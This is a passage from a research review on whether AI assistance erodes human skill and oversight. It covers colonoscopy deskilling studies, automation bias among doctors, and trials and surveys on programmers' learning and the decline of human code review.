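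The accidents that remain are often ones where flying skill matters. Citing industry figures, Leonidov reports that loss of control accounted for nearly a third of fatal airline accidents in 2012–2016. Of 30 loss-of-control accidents, 27 were fatal, killing 949 people in total. These accidents are easy to overlook in an overall rate, as are rare but severe faults in reviewed work.

The safety record also comes from an industry that has tried to maintain its pilots' skills. Airlines regularly test pilots in simulators, and both the FAA and its European counterpart have encouraged airlines to let crews fly by hand when conditions are suitable. A software firm therefore can't use the record to predict what would happen if its engineers stopped writing code altogether and nobody tested them.

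### What carries over to desk work

The hand-flying skills that Casner's pilots kept best have almost no equivalent in office work. Reviewers of code or contracts rely on the kind of thinking that the pilots found hard, such as keeping a model of the whole system in mind and working out which of two conflicting pieces of evidence is wrong. If thinking skills fade before practised movements, disuse may harm office workers' skills more than pilots'. An engineer might still type familiar code without hesitation after losing track of how the parts of a large program fit together.

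The pilots' results also suggest that a rusty reviewer might notice a fault but fail to confirm or explain it. The pilots nearly always noticed that an instrument looked odd, but many did not compare it with a second one or work out what was wrong. Similarly, some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* produced evidence of a defect and misread it. A firm that tests its reviewers should therefore check whether they can confirm and explain a fault as well as flag it.

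Reviewers have more time than pilots to look things up, but they also have to know when to look. Having the information at hand was not enough for six of Casner's pilots, who failed to fly a heading that was printed on the chart in front of them.

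## What has AI done to doctors' skills?

Medical researchers have tested the same doctors before and after automation changed their work, which none of the aviation studies did with pilots. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now analyse the video during the procedure and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. If doctors come to rely on the boxes, they may spot fewer growths when the system is off.

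Hospitals usually judge these doctors, called endoscopists, by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. The rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas they find, because nobody knows how many they missed. It can fall because doctors overlook more adenomas or because fewer of their patients have any.

### A drop at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, with the system on for some days and off for others. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived, so that doctors could get used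 to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Before AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

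Disuse is also an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Osmani suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

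Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is also closer to lost attention than to lost skill. They think reliance on AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less over the colonoscopy image when AI was on. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov described this as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". Doctors could keep this habit when the system is off.

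### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it was introduced, including those done without it. Osmani pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera would help to test this, but the researchers had none. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important gap.

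The patients changed as well. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the adenoma detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the later patients may have been healthier in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether patients were assigned to unaided colonoscopies at random after AI was introduced.

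The colonoscopies done *with* AI give another reason for doubt. In those months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it in the autumn. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system had raised the rate by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower the rate with or without the AI. Deskilling could also lower it, but only if the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it.

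Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their finding may explain part of AI's success in randomised trials. If doctors in the comparison groups had also used AI at other times, they may have performed worse than usual without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking how each trial worked.

Another objection is that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly in the study, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, in line with the drop in the main outcome. The number varies so much between patients that a drop of this size could be chance.

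The results for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, are more reassuring. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after, so any additional growths they missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones. The study did not count sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to miss. The researchers agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions.

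Budzyń and colleagues discuss several of these weaknesses in their paper. They say they compared short periods to limit the effect of changes over time, and they accept that rates may have fallen furthest at the centres where they were highest partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. In their published reply to critics, they call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, also treats the finding as a signal that needs testing.

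Other doctors accept the drop but dispute that it is harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can leave some of the spotting to AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure those tasks, so nobody knows whether the Polish doctors got better at them.

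### No loss at three Norwegian clinics

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the two results do not come from rival research groups.

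Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided performance in either group. The table compares the experienced Norwegian doctors with the Polish ones.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% |
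| Unaided, after AI arrived | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Odds ratio, unaided after vs before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89), adjusted | 0.93 (0.76–1.12), unadjusted |

The Norwegian result does not cleanly refute the Polish one, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and only some polyps are adenomas. The Norwegian study relied on doctors' visual estimates of each polyp's size and counted polyps without laboratory confirmation of their type. If AI mainly makes doctors less alert to tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the effect.

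The two studies' confidence intervals also overlap, at odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89. For doctors who start at about 28%, an odds ratio in that range would mean a fall of two to five percentage points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, results at least this far apart would occur about 7% of the time. The Norwegian study therefore suggests that a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely for these doctors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

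AI also gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable gain, so they may have had little to depend on. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked the tool, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignored the AI's boxes would not lose much when the boxes disappeared. But the lack of a gain doesn't prove that they ignored them. They could have let the AI do some of the searching, looked less carefully and ended up with the same total.

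Other studies disagree about how much experienced doctors gain. In a German trial covered by ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026), experienced examiners found adenomas about equally often with and without AI. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), junior doctors benefited, but the overall gain was not significant. But in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, covered by Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), doctors of all skill levels found more adenomas with AI. Researchers would learn more about deskilling by taking AI away from doctors who had clearly benefited from it.

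The less experienced Norwegian doctors did benefit from AI, finding polyps in 31.9% of patients before it, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. The last figure is weak evidence of lasting improvement because it mostly reflects the work of four of the seven doctors. The other three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds of finding polyps were almost the same in the first and last phases (odds ratio 1.03).

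This is mild evidence against never-skilling, because these doctors were no worse after a period with AI than before it. However, an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and some may still have been learning when the study began. Ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill, or they might have improved more without AI. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown whether either happened.

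### Three years in Japan, and six trainees

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI changes how doctors search only while they use it regularly, the effect might disappear once they stop. That would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Doctors worked both with and without it throughout, as in Poland. Across 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, their unaided adenoma detection rate did not decline. Doctors whose rate had been at least 25% before AI arrived continued to improve without it, and the others showed no significant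 change.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), in *Endoscopy*, the journal that published the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill here too. The editorial wrongly says that the drop in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

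In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point to a more worrying pattern in the Japanese results, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. A doctor is unlikely to need AI to see a growth of that size, so they think the patients probably differed in ways their matching did not capture. The comparison concerns how doctors work with the AI on, so it does not show whether they lose skill.

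Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) tested for never-skilling more directly in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it, and found that those who had trained with AI did better. But the study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

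These studies give little reason to think that part-time use of AI quickly destroys an endoscopist's skill. The drop in the Polish study may have been real, but the larger studies in Norway and Japan did not find one. None of the studies tested doctors who had used AI for every colonoscopy for years.

### When the AI is wrong

Doctors can make mistakes with AI without having lost any skill, because they can also show automation bias, which means accepting a wrong suggestion despite other available evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on this bias by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. In 12 of 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong.

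| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the other group to give the correct rating, although even they were wrong more than half the time. This supports the idea that catching a machine's mistakes takes skill. When the suggestions were right, the two groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that it no longer needed its most experienced radiologists.

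The experiment compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the radiologists might have misjudged the same mammograms on their own, so the figures may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Older research did compare readers with and without computer prompts, and found that wrong prompts caused them to miss cancers they had identified correctly without help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of decision-support systems for tasks such as reading heart traces and prescribing drugs, which found that wrong advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

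In an experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label. A junior doctor who defers to a mistaken senior colleague has much the same problem, though a hospital can give the same AI to every doctor at once.

Juniors seem more vulnerable in other kinds of medical work too. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. The same review describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they had been without AI. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

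Checking a chatbot's advice is closer to reviewing a written document. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave some doctors chatbot advice that contained errors and gave others error-free advice. All the doctors had trained in using AI and could ignore the advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those with faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower overall and 18.3 points lower on choosing the most likely diagnosis.

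Every doctor in the trial had the training, so nobody knows whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. The trial therefore cannot support the newsletter's conclusion that "this isn't an education problem".

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) includes the unaided comparison that Dratsch's and Qazi's experiments lacked. In it, 46 doctors answered medical questions on their own and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, and they gained overall because the model corrected more mistakes than it caused.

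Doctors were much worse at telling correct answers from misleading ones when the answers came with citations. Without a supporting citation, they adopted 34% of the answers that would have corrected them and 8% of those that would have misled them. With one, they adopted 77% and 65%. If each switch to a correct answer counts as a hit and each switch to a wrong one as a false alarm, their d′ was about 1.0 without citations and about 0.4 with them. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with citations may have been harder to judge. Giving more weight to an answer with a source is also reasonable, which makes misleading sources hard to guard against.

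Doctors can also trust an AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model scored 92% on its own, so the doctors with access must have failed to use much of its good advice. If hospitals respond to automation bias by telling doctors to be more sceptical, the doctors may catch more errors but also reject more correct advice.

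Doctors might stay more independent if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors made better diagnoses with AI in either role than with conventional resources, but they did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

Some of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Current models are much better, so doctors should see fewer wrong answers. But the remaining errors may be no easier to catch, and a stronger model's arguments for them may be more convincing.

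### Doctors who learn to judge by judging

The review paradox concerns people who used to produce work and now only check it. A radiologist reading a mammogram doesn't fit that description, because a machine has always produced the image and the radiologist's job is to decide whether anything is wrong. Endoscopists do produce something, because they steer the camera and expose the bowel wall, but spotting an adenoma on the screen is also a judgement.

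Doctors learn these skills by making many such judgements under supervision. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' adenoma detection rates rose after they had done more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. The study estimated that adequate detection required experience of about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. Trainees also get feedback from laboratory tests, which show whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but they rarely find out about the adenomas they missed.

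The most general form of the paradox is doubtful on this evidence, because people can become expert judges without first learning to produce what they judge, if they get enough cases and reliable feedback. But AI can also take away their practice at judging. In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common.

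The women in the trial were better off, even though the radiologists got less practice. The trial did not test how well the radiologists read scans without AI, so it does not show whether they got worse at it. A decline would matter mainly when the AI failed or when they had to catch its mistakes.

In software, the closest equivalent to the colonoscopy AI is a tool that marks suspicious lines for a human reviewer, not an agent that writes the program. If the Polish result is genuine, it suggests that reviewers who get used to such a tool may look less carefully when it is off. It is weak evidence about an engineer who has stopped writing code but still reads all of it without help. That engineer may be more like a radiologist who reads scans all day, and could stay good at finding faults if they regularly learned which ones they had missed.

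The chatbot trials come closer to testing the paradox, because an AI produces a diagnosis and a doctor decides whether to accept it. But doctors in these trials could still draw on their experience of making diagnoses, so the results don't show how well they would review an AI's work after years of only reviewing. To find that out, researchers would have to follow doctors who mainly approve AI diagnoses and compare them with colleagues who still make their own.

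## What has AI done to programmers' skills and to code review?

Some programmers now mainly approve work that an AI has produced, which few doctors do yet. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company where the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. Programmers at firms like this clearly get much less practice at writing code because of automation. It is harder to establish whether they have become worse at judging it.

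### What a code reviewer has to understand

Most software teams change their programs through pull requests. A programmer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it and either comments or approves before the change becomes part of the shared program. Reviewers look for mistakes and for code that will be hard to maintain. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only about 15% of the changes prompted by code review alter what the program does. The rest improve things like its structure and documentation.

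Khojah and colleagues also ran a review experiment, and the code they used varied widely in how hard it was to judge. In one file, a function that converts Celsius to kelvin is described as converting to Fahrenheit, and anyone who reads both the code and the description can see that something is wrong. The same function returns the number unchanged if the user asks it to convert a temperature *difference*. This also looks like a mistake, but it is correct because a rise of ten degrees Celsius is also a rise of ten kelvin. A reviewer has to know this to leave the code alone.

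Another file has code that copies any stored settings and then adds new ones to the copy. If there are none, there is no copy to add to and the program crashes. Each line looks reasonable, so a reviewer will find the fault only by imagining a case that doesn't appear in the code and working out what would happen.

The reviewer of a real program also needs to know what a change is for and which other parts of the program depend on it. The exams that compared how well beginners read and write code tested little of this. Programmers learn much of it by working on the program themselves.

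### Worried and unworried engineers at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for the study that named the "paradox of supervision". Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half used it every day to find and fix bugs.

Several of the worried engineers missed what they used to learn by accident. One said that people who debug a hard problem themselves read a lot of code and documents that don't help solve it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude takes them straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. A third worried less about being unable to write code than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that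 I care about".

Other engineers rejected the worry. One thought AI had sped up their learning because they could test ideas more quickly. Another had lost only skills they considered unimportant, such as making charts, and said they could still write critical code very well.

Engineers also gave Claude work they had never been able to do well. One used it for infrastructure problems because they didn't know Git or Linux very well, two tools that most programmers use daily. Another, who normally worked on the parts of programs that users don't see, built a complex user interface with it and said they could not have done so alone. These engineers have not lost a skill, but they are reviewing work they lack the skill to produce. A security engineer recalled that Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a talented junior. The security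 engineer had the experience to see the danger, which someone working outside their own field might miss.

The study has limits. The responses were not anonymous, and the staff were commenting on their employer's product. About half of the respondents answered a post on internal channels, and the rest replied to a direct message, which had a 31% response rate, so people with strong views were probably more likely to take part. The respondents were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old.

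Most importantly, Anthropic did not test anyone's skill. The engineers who felt rusty could be wrong, and so could those who felt unharmed, since the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot did not notice it.

### A trial with 52 programmers

To measure skill directly, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked.

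Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because they did not want errors in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, to affect the scores. Programmers can easily correct such errors with an AI or a web search.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

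The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and fixing some of them required understanding how Trio works. If this explanation is right, a better AI would leave programmers with even less practice at debugging. But the researchers had not planned to compare question types, and each type had only a few questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

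Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
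| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. Each group is tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the high scorers may already have been more curious or more able.

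Still, the two people who scored 86% did not write the code themselves. If larger studies found the same, programmers could learn a new tool by having an AI write the code and then studying it, which would be evidence against the premise that people learn to judge work by producing it. People who copied out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing does not seem to matter.

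Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. So experienced programmers, not just beginners, may understand a new tool less well if they rely on AI when they first use it.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when an AI does it, but argues that they may make up for this by doing more tasks. Someone who learns three quarters as much from each task learns the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks. Output per programmer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, so if its programmers learned three quarters as much from each task, they would now be learning 50% more than before.

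The weak point is the assumption of three quarters, which Goedecke offers only as an illustration. We can't get a better figure from the trial, because nobody took the quiz before using Trio, so we don't know how many questions people could have answered without learning anything. People who do extra tasks may also learn a little about many parts of a program without understanding them well enough to find a subtle fault. Goedecke suspects that nothing can replace working through a program "painstakingly" by hand.

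Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model and that half of the AI group spent time retyping the AI's code. Both points weaken the finding that AI saved little time, but they weaken the finding about learning less, since people who pasted the code learned no more than people who retyped it.

The trial tested never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one), and answering quiz questions about a library differs from reviewing a change to a large program. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and someone who then used Trio at work for a month might catch up.

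The evidence on established skill is much thinner. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, bases its discussion of skill atrophy on "at least three empirical studies", two of them from AI companies. The review notes that those two reached conclusions against the companies' commercial interests, which makes deliberate bias less of a worry.

### Programmers who have stopped writing code

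What programmers say about their own work can't show whether they have lost skill, but it does show how much practice they still get.

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a developer with 20 years' experience said there was "no way I'll EVER go back to coding by hand". The study found that experienced developers planned their work before handing it to agents and checked everything that came back. A programmer who works like this writes little code but still reads a lot of it, and might keep their reviewing skill by reading, as a radiologist does.

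*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compares engineers' accounts of their work with and without AI. With AI, they reported learning fewer new programming languages and relying less on detailed knowledge of software libraries. The study also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant to the job. If so, the debate over whether reviewing alone can maintain a programmer's skill may not matter much in practice, because many programmers will do little careful reviewing either.

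Some developers already believe that their profession is losing its skills. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes one who thinks that people need to be experienced engineers to use AI well, but can become experienced only by working without it. "How are we going to get new experienced engineers?" the commenter asks. Posts like this show that the worry is common in some forums, but they are weak evidence that it is correct, since people who are happy with their tools have less reason to join a discussion about slop.

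### Finding faults in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners. But beginners can often repair a fault when someone tells them it is there. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in a first programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in English, an AI wrote it, and the system ran it against hidden tests. If the program passed, the system usually replaced it with a version that contained a small bug. Students often repaired these bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed after an inserted bug than after a fault that came from their own description.

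So people who are still learning to program can repair small faults in code they didn't write. But Pădurean and colleagues warned the students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them a failing test. A reviewer at work often has neither clue. The students' task was closer to debugging than to deciding whether a change is good enough to use.

Some kinds of fault are also harder to catch than others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a study of 333 bugs in code from older AI models. Programmers considered two kinds especially hard to find and fix: code that misinterpreted the request, and code that failed to handle an unusual case. The crash over missing settings is of the second kind. To catch either, a reviewer has to compare the code with something outside it, either the original request or the case it missed.

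In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it. This may not help them find serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention, much as the boxes that AI draws on a colonoscopy video might redirect a doctor's. Using AI also gives reviewers less practice at working out for themselves what code does.

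Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code has a limited effect. Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review four files with planted faults while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some parts to an AI. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers did not count how many faults participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

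*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, had a similar result. Most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they reported checking both in much the same way. A firm therefore can't assume that distrust of AI will make its reviewers compensate for lost skill.

### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set out to double the number of pull requests its engineers completed. The researchers had records for 802 developers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. Much of the uncertainty comes from early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once.

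The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The firm dealt with this mainly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

These figures are better evidence of a shortage of time than of a loss of skill. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so the firm was probably getting more commented reviews than before, but the number of changes had grown much faster.

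Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written code as with other code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Some of the decline may be because changes have become longer, which lowers the rate even if people write just as many comments. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated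 pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that another AI usually reviewed the rest.

When review got worse at the company in He and colleagues' study, reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Taken at face value, this suggests that the firm lost little when people commented on a smaller share of the code.

This could be true because the AI wrote code with fewer faults, or because the AI reviewers caught the faults that people no longer looked for. Human comments may also have prevented few reverts to begin with, since most changes that come out of review don't affect what a program does. Given the formula for the escape rate, even a perfect count of escaped faults would not show whether the reviewers were still good at their job.

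Reverts are also a very imperfect count of faults. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A security hole that nobody has found yet does not show up in the figures. Developers can also deal with a fault by fixing it, and He and colleagues estimate that developers' use of AI raised the number of bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code.

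The faults also had little time to appear. The steepest rise in AI-written code came after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. He and colleagues found no sign that developers submitted more bug fixes in the week or two after an AI-written change, but code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause problems. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

To find out how good its reviewers are, a firm would have to do something like the Boston mammogram study and mix changes with known faults into their ordinary work. It could then compare the detection rate from year to year.

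### Is AI the next compiler?

Some programmers think that losing the ability to write code matters no more than earlier losses did. The first programmers flipped switches or wrote in assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for the processor. Compilers later made it possible to write in more readable languages by translating them into those instructions. Most programmers today can't write assembly, and software still works. Anthropic's study raises the possibility that English is the next programming language. One Anthropic engineer was glad to have learned how to build basic data structures by hand, but no longer cared about doing so. Another also compared AI to the earlier change in languages, but added that most engineers lost a deep understanding of how programs use memory because of that change.

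The comparison works for some skills. Shen and Tamkin left syntax out of their quiz for much the same reason. A programmer who forgets where the brackets go can look it up, and can probably still see that a program crashes when there are no stored settings.

The comparison with compilers works less well for review. Programmers seldom check a compiler's output, partly because compilers rarely make mistakes and partly because the source code already settles what the program should do. Every line has a precise meaning, and the compiler determines only how to carry it out. Compilers moved review from assembly to this more readable but still exact code, which people write and their colleagues check.

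A request in English usually leaves some details undecided. Suppose someone asks an AI to add a refund button to a shop's website. The request doesn't specify whether a customer can claim the same refund twice, or what should happen if the bank's system fails halfway through. The AI has to choose, and unless it reports its choices, people can discover them only by reading the code or when something goes wrong. Given the same request again, the AI may choose differently. Even an AI that never made a programming error could choose something the shop didn't want.

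Pădurean and colleagues give the example of a student who had to write a program that sorted part of a list, but asked the AI to *reverse* that part. The AI followed the request correctly, so its program didn't do what the assignment required.

Students mostly dealt with these failures by improving the request, for instance by adding a constraint or an unusual case. This partly supports the comparison with compilers, since the students were correcting their English much as a programmer corrects source code. But they knew something was wrong only because their teachers had written tests. Without the tests, they would have had to read the code or try the program.

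Better AI reviewers don't entirely remove this difficulty. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed short functions, each with one planted bug. They found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending largely on whether the code made its intended behavior clear. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs of one test, the AI raised a different issue and reported that the function was correct. A person who knew which method the business used could have caught the mistake, even without being a better programmer than the AI.

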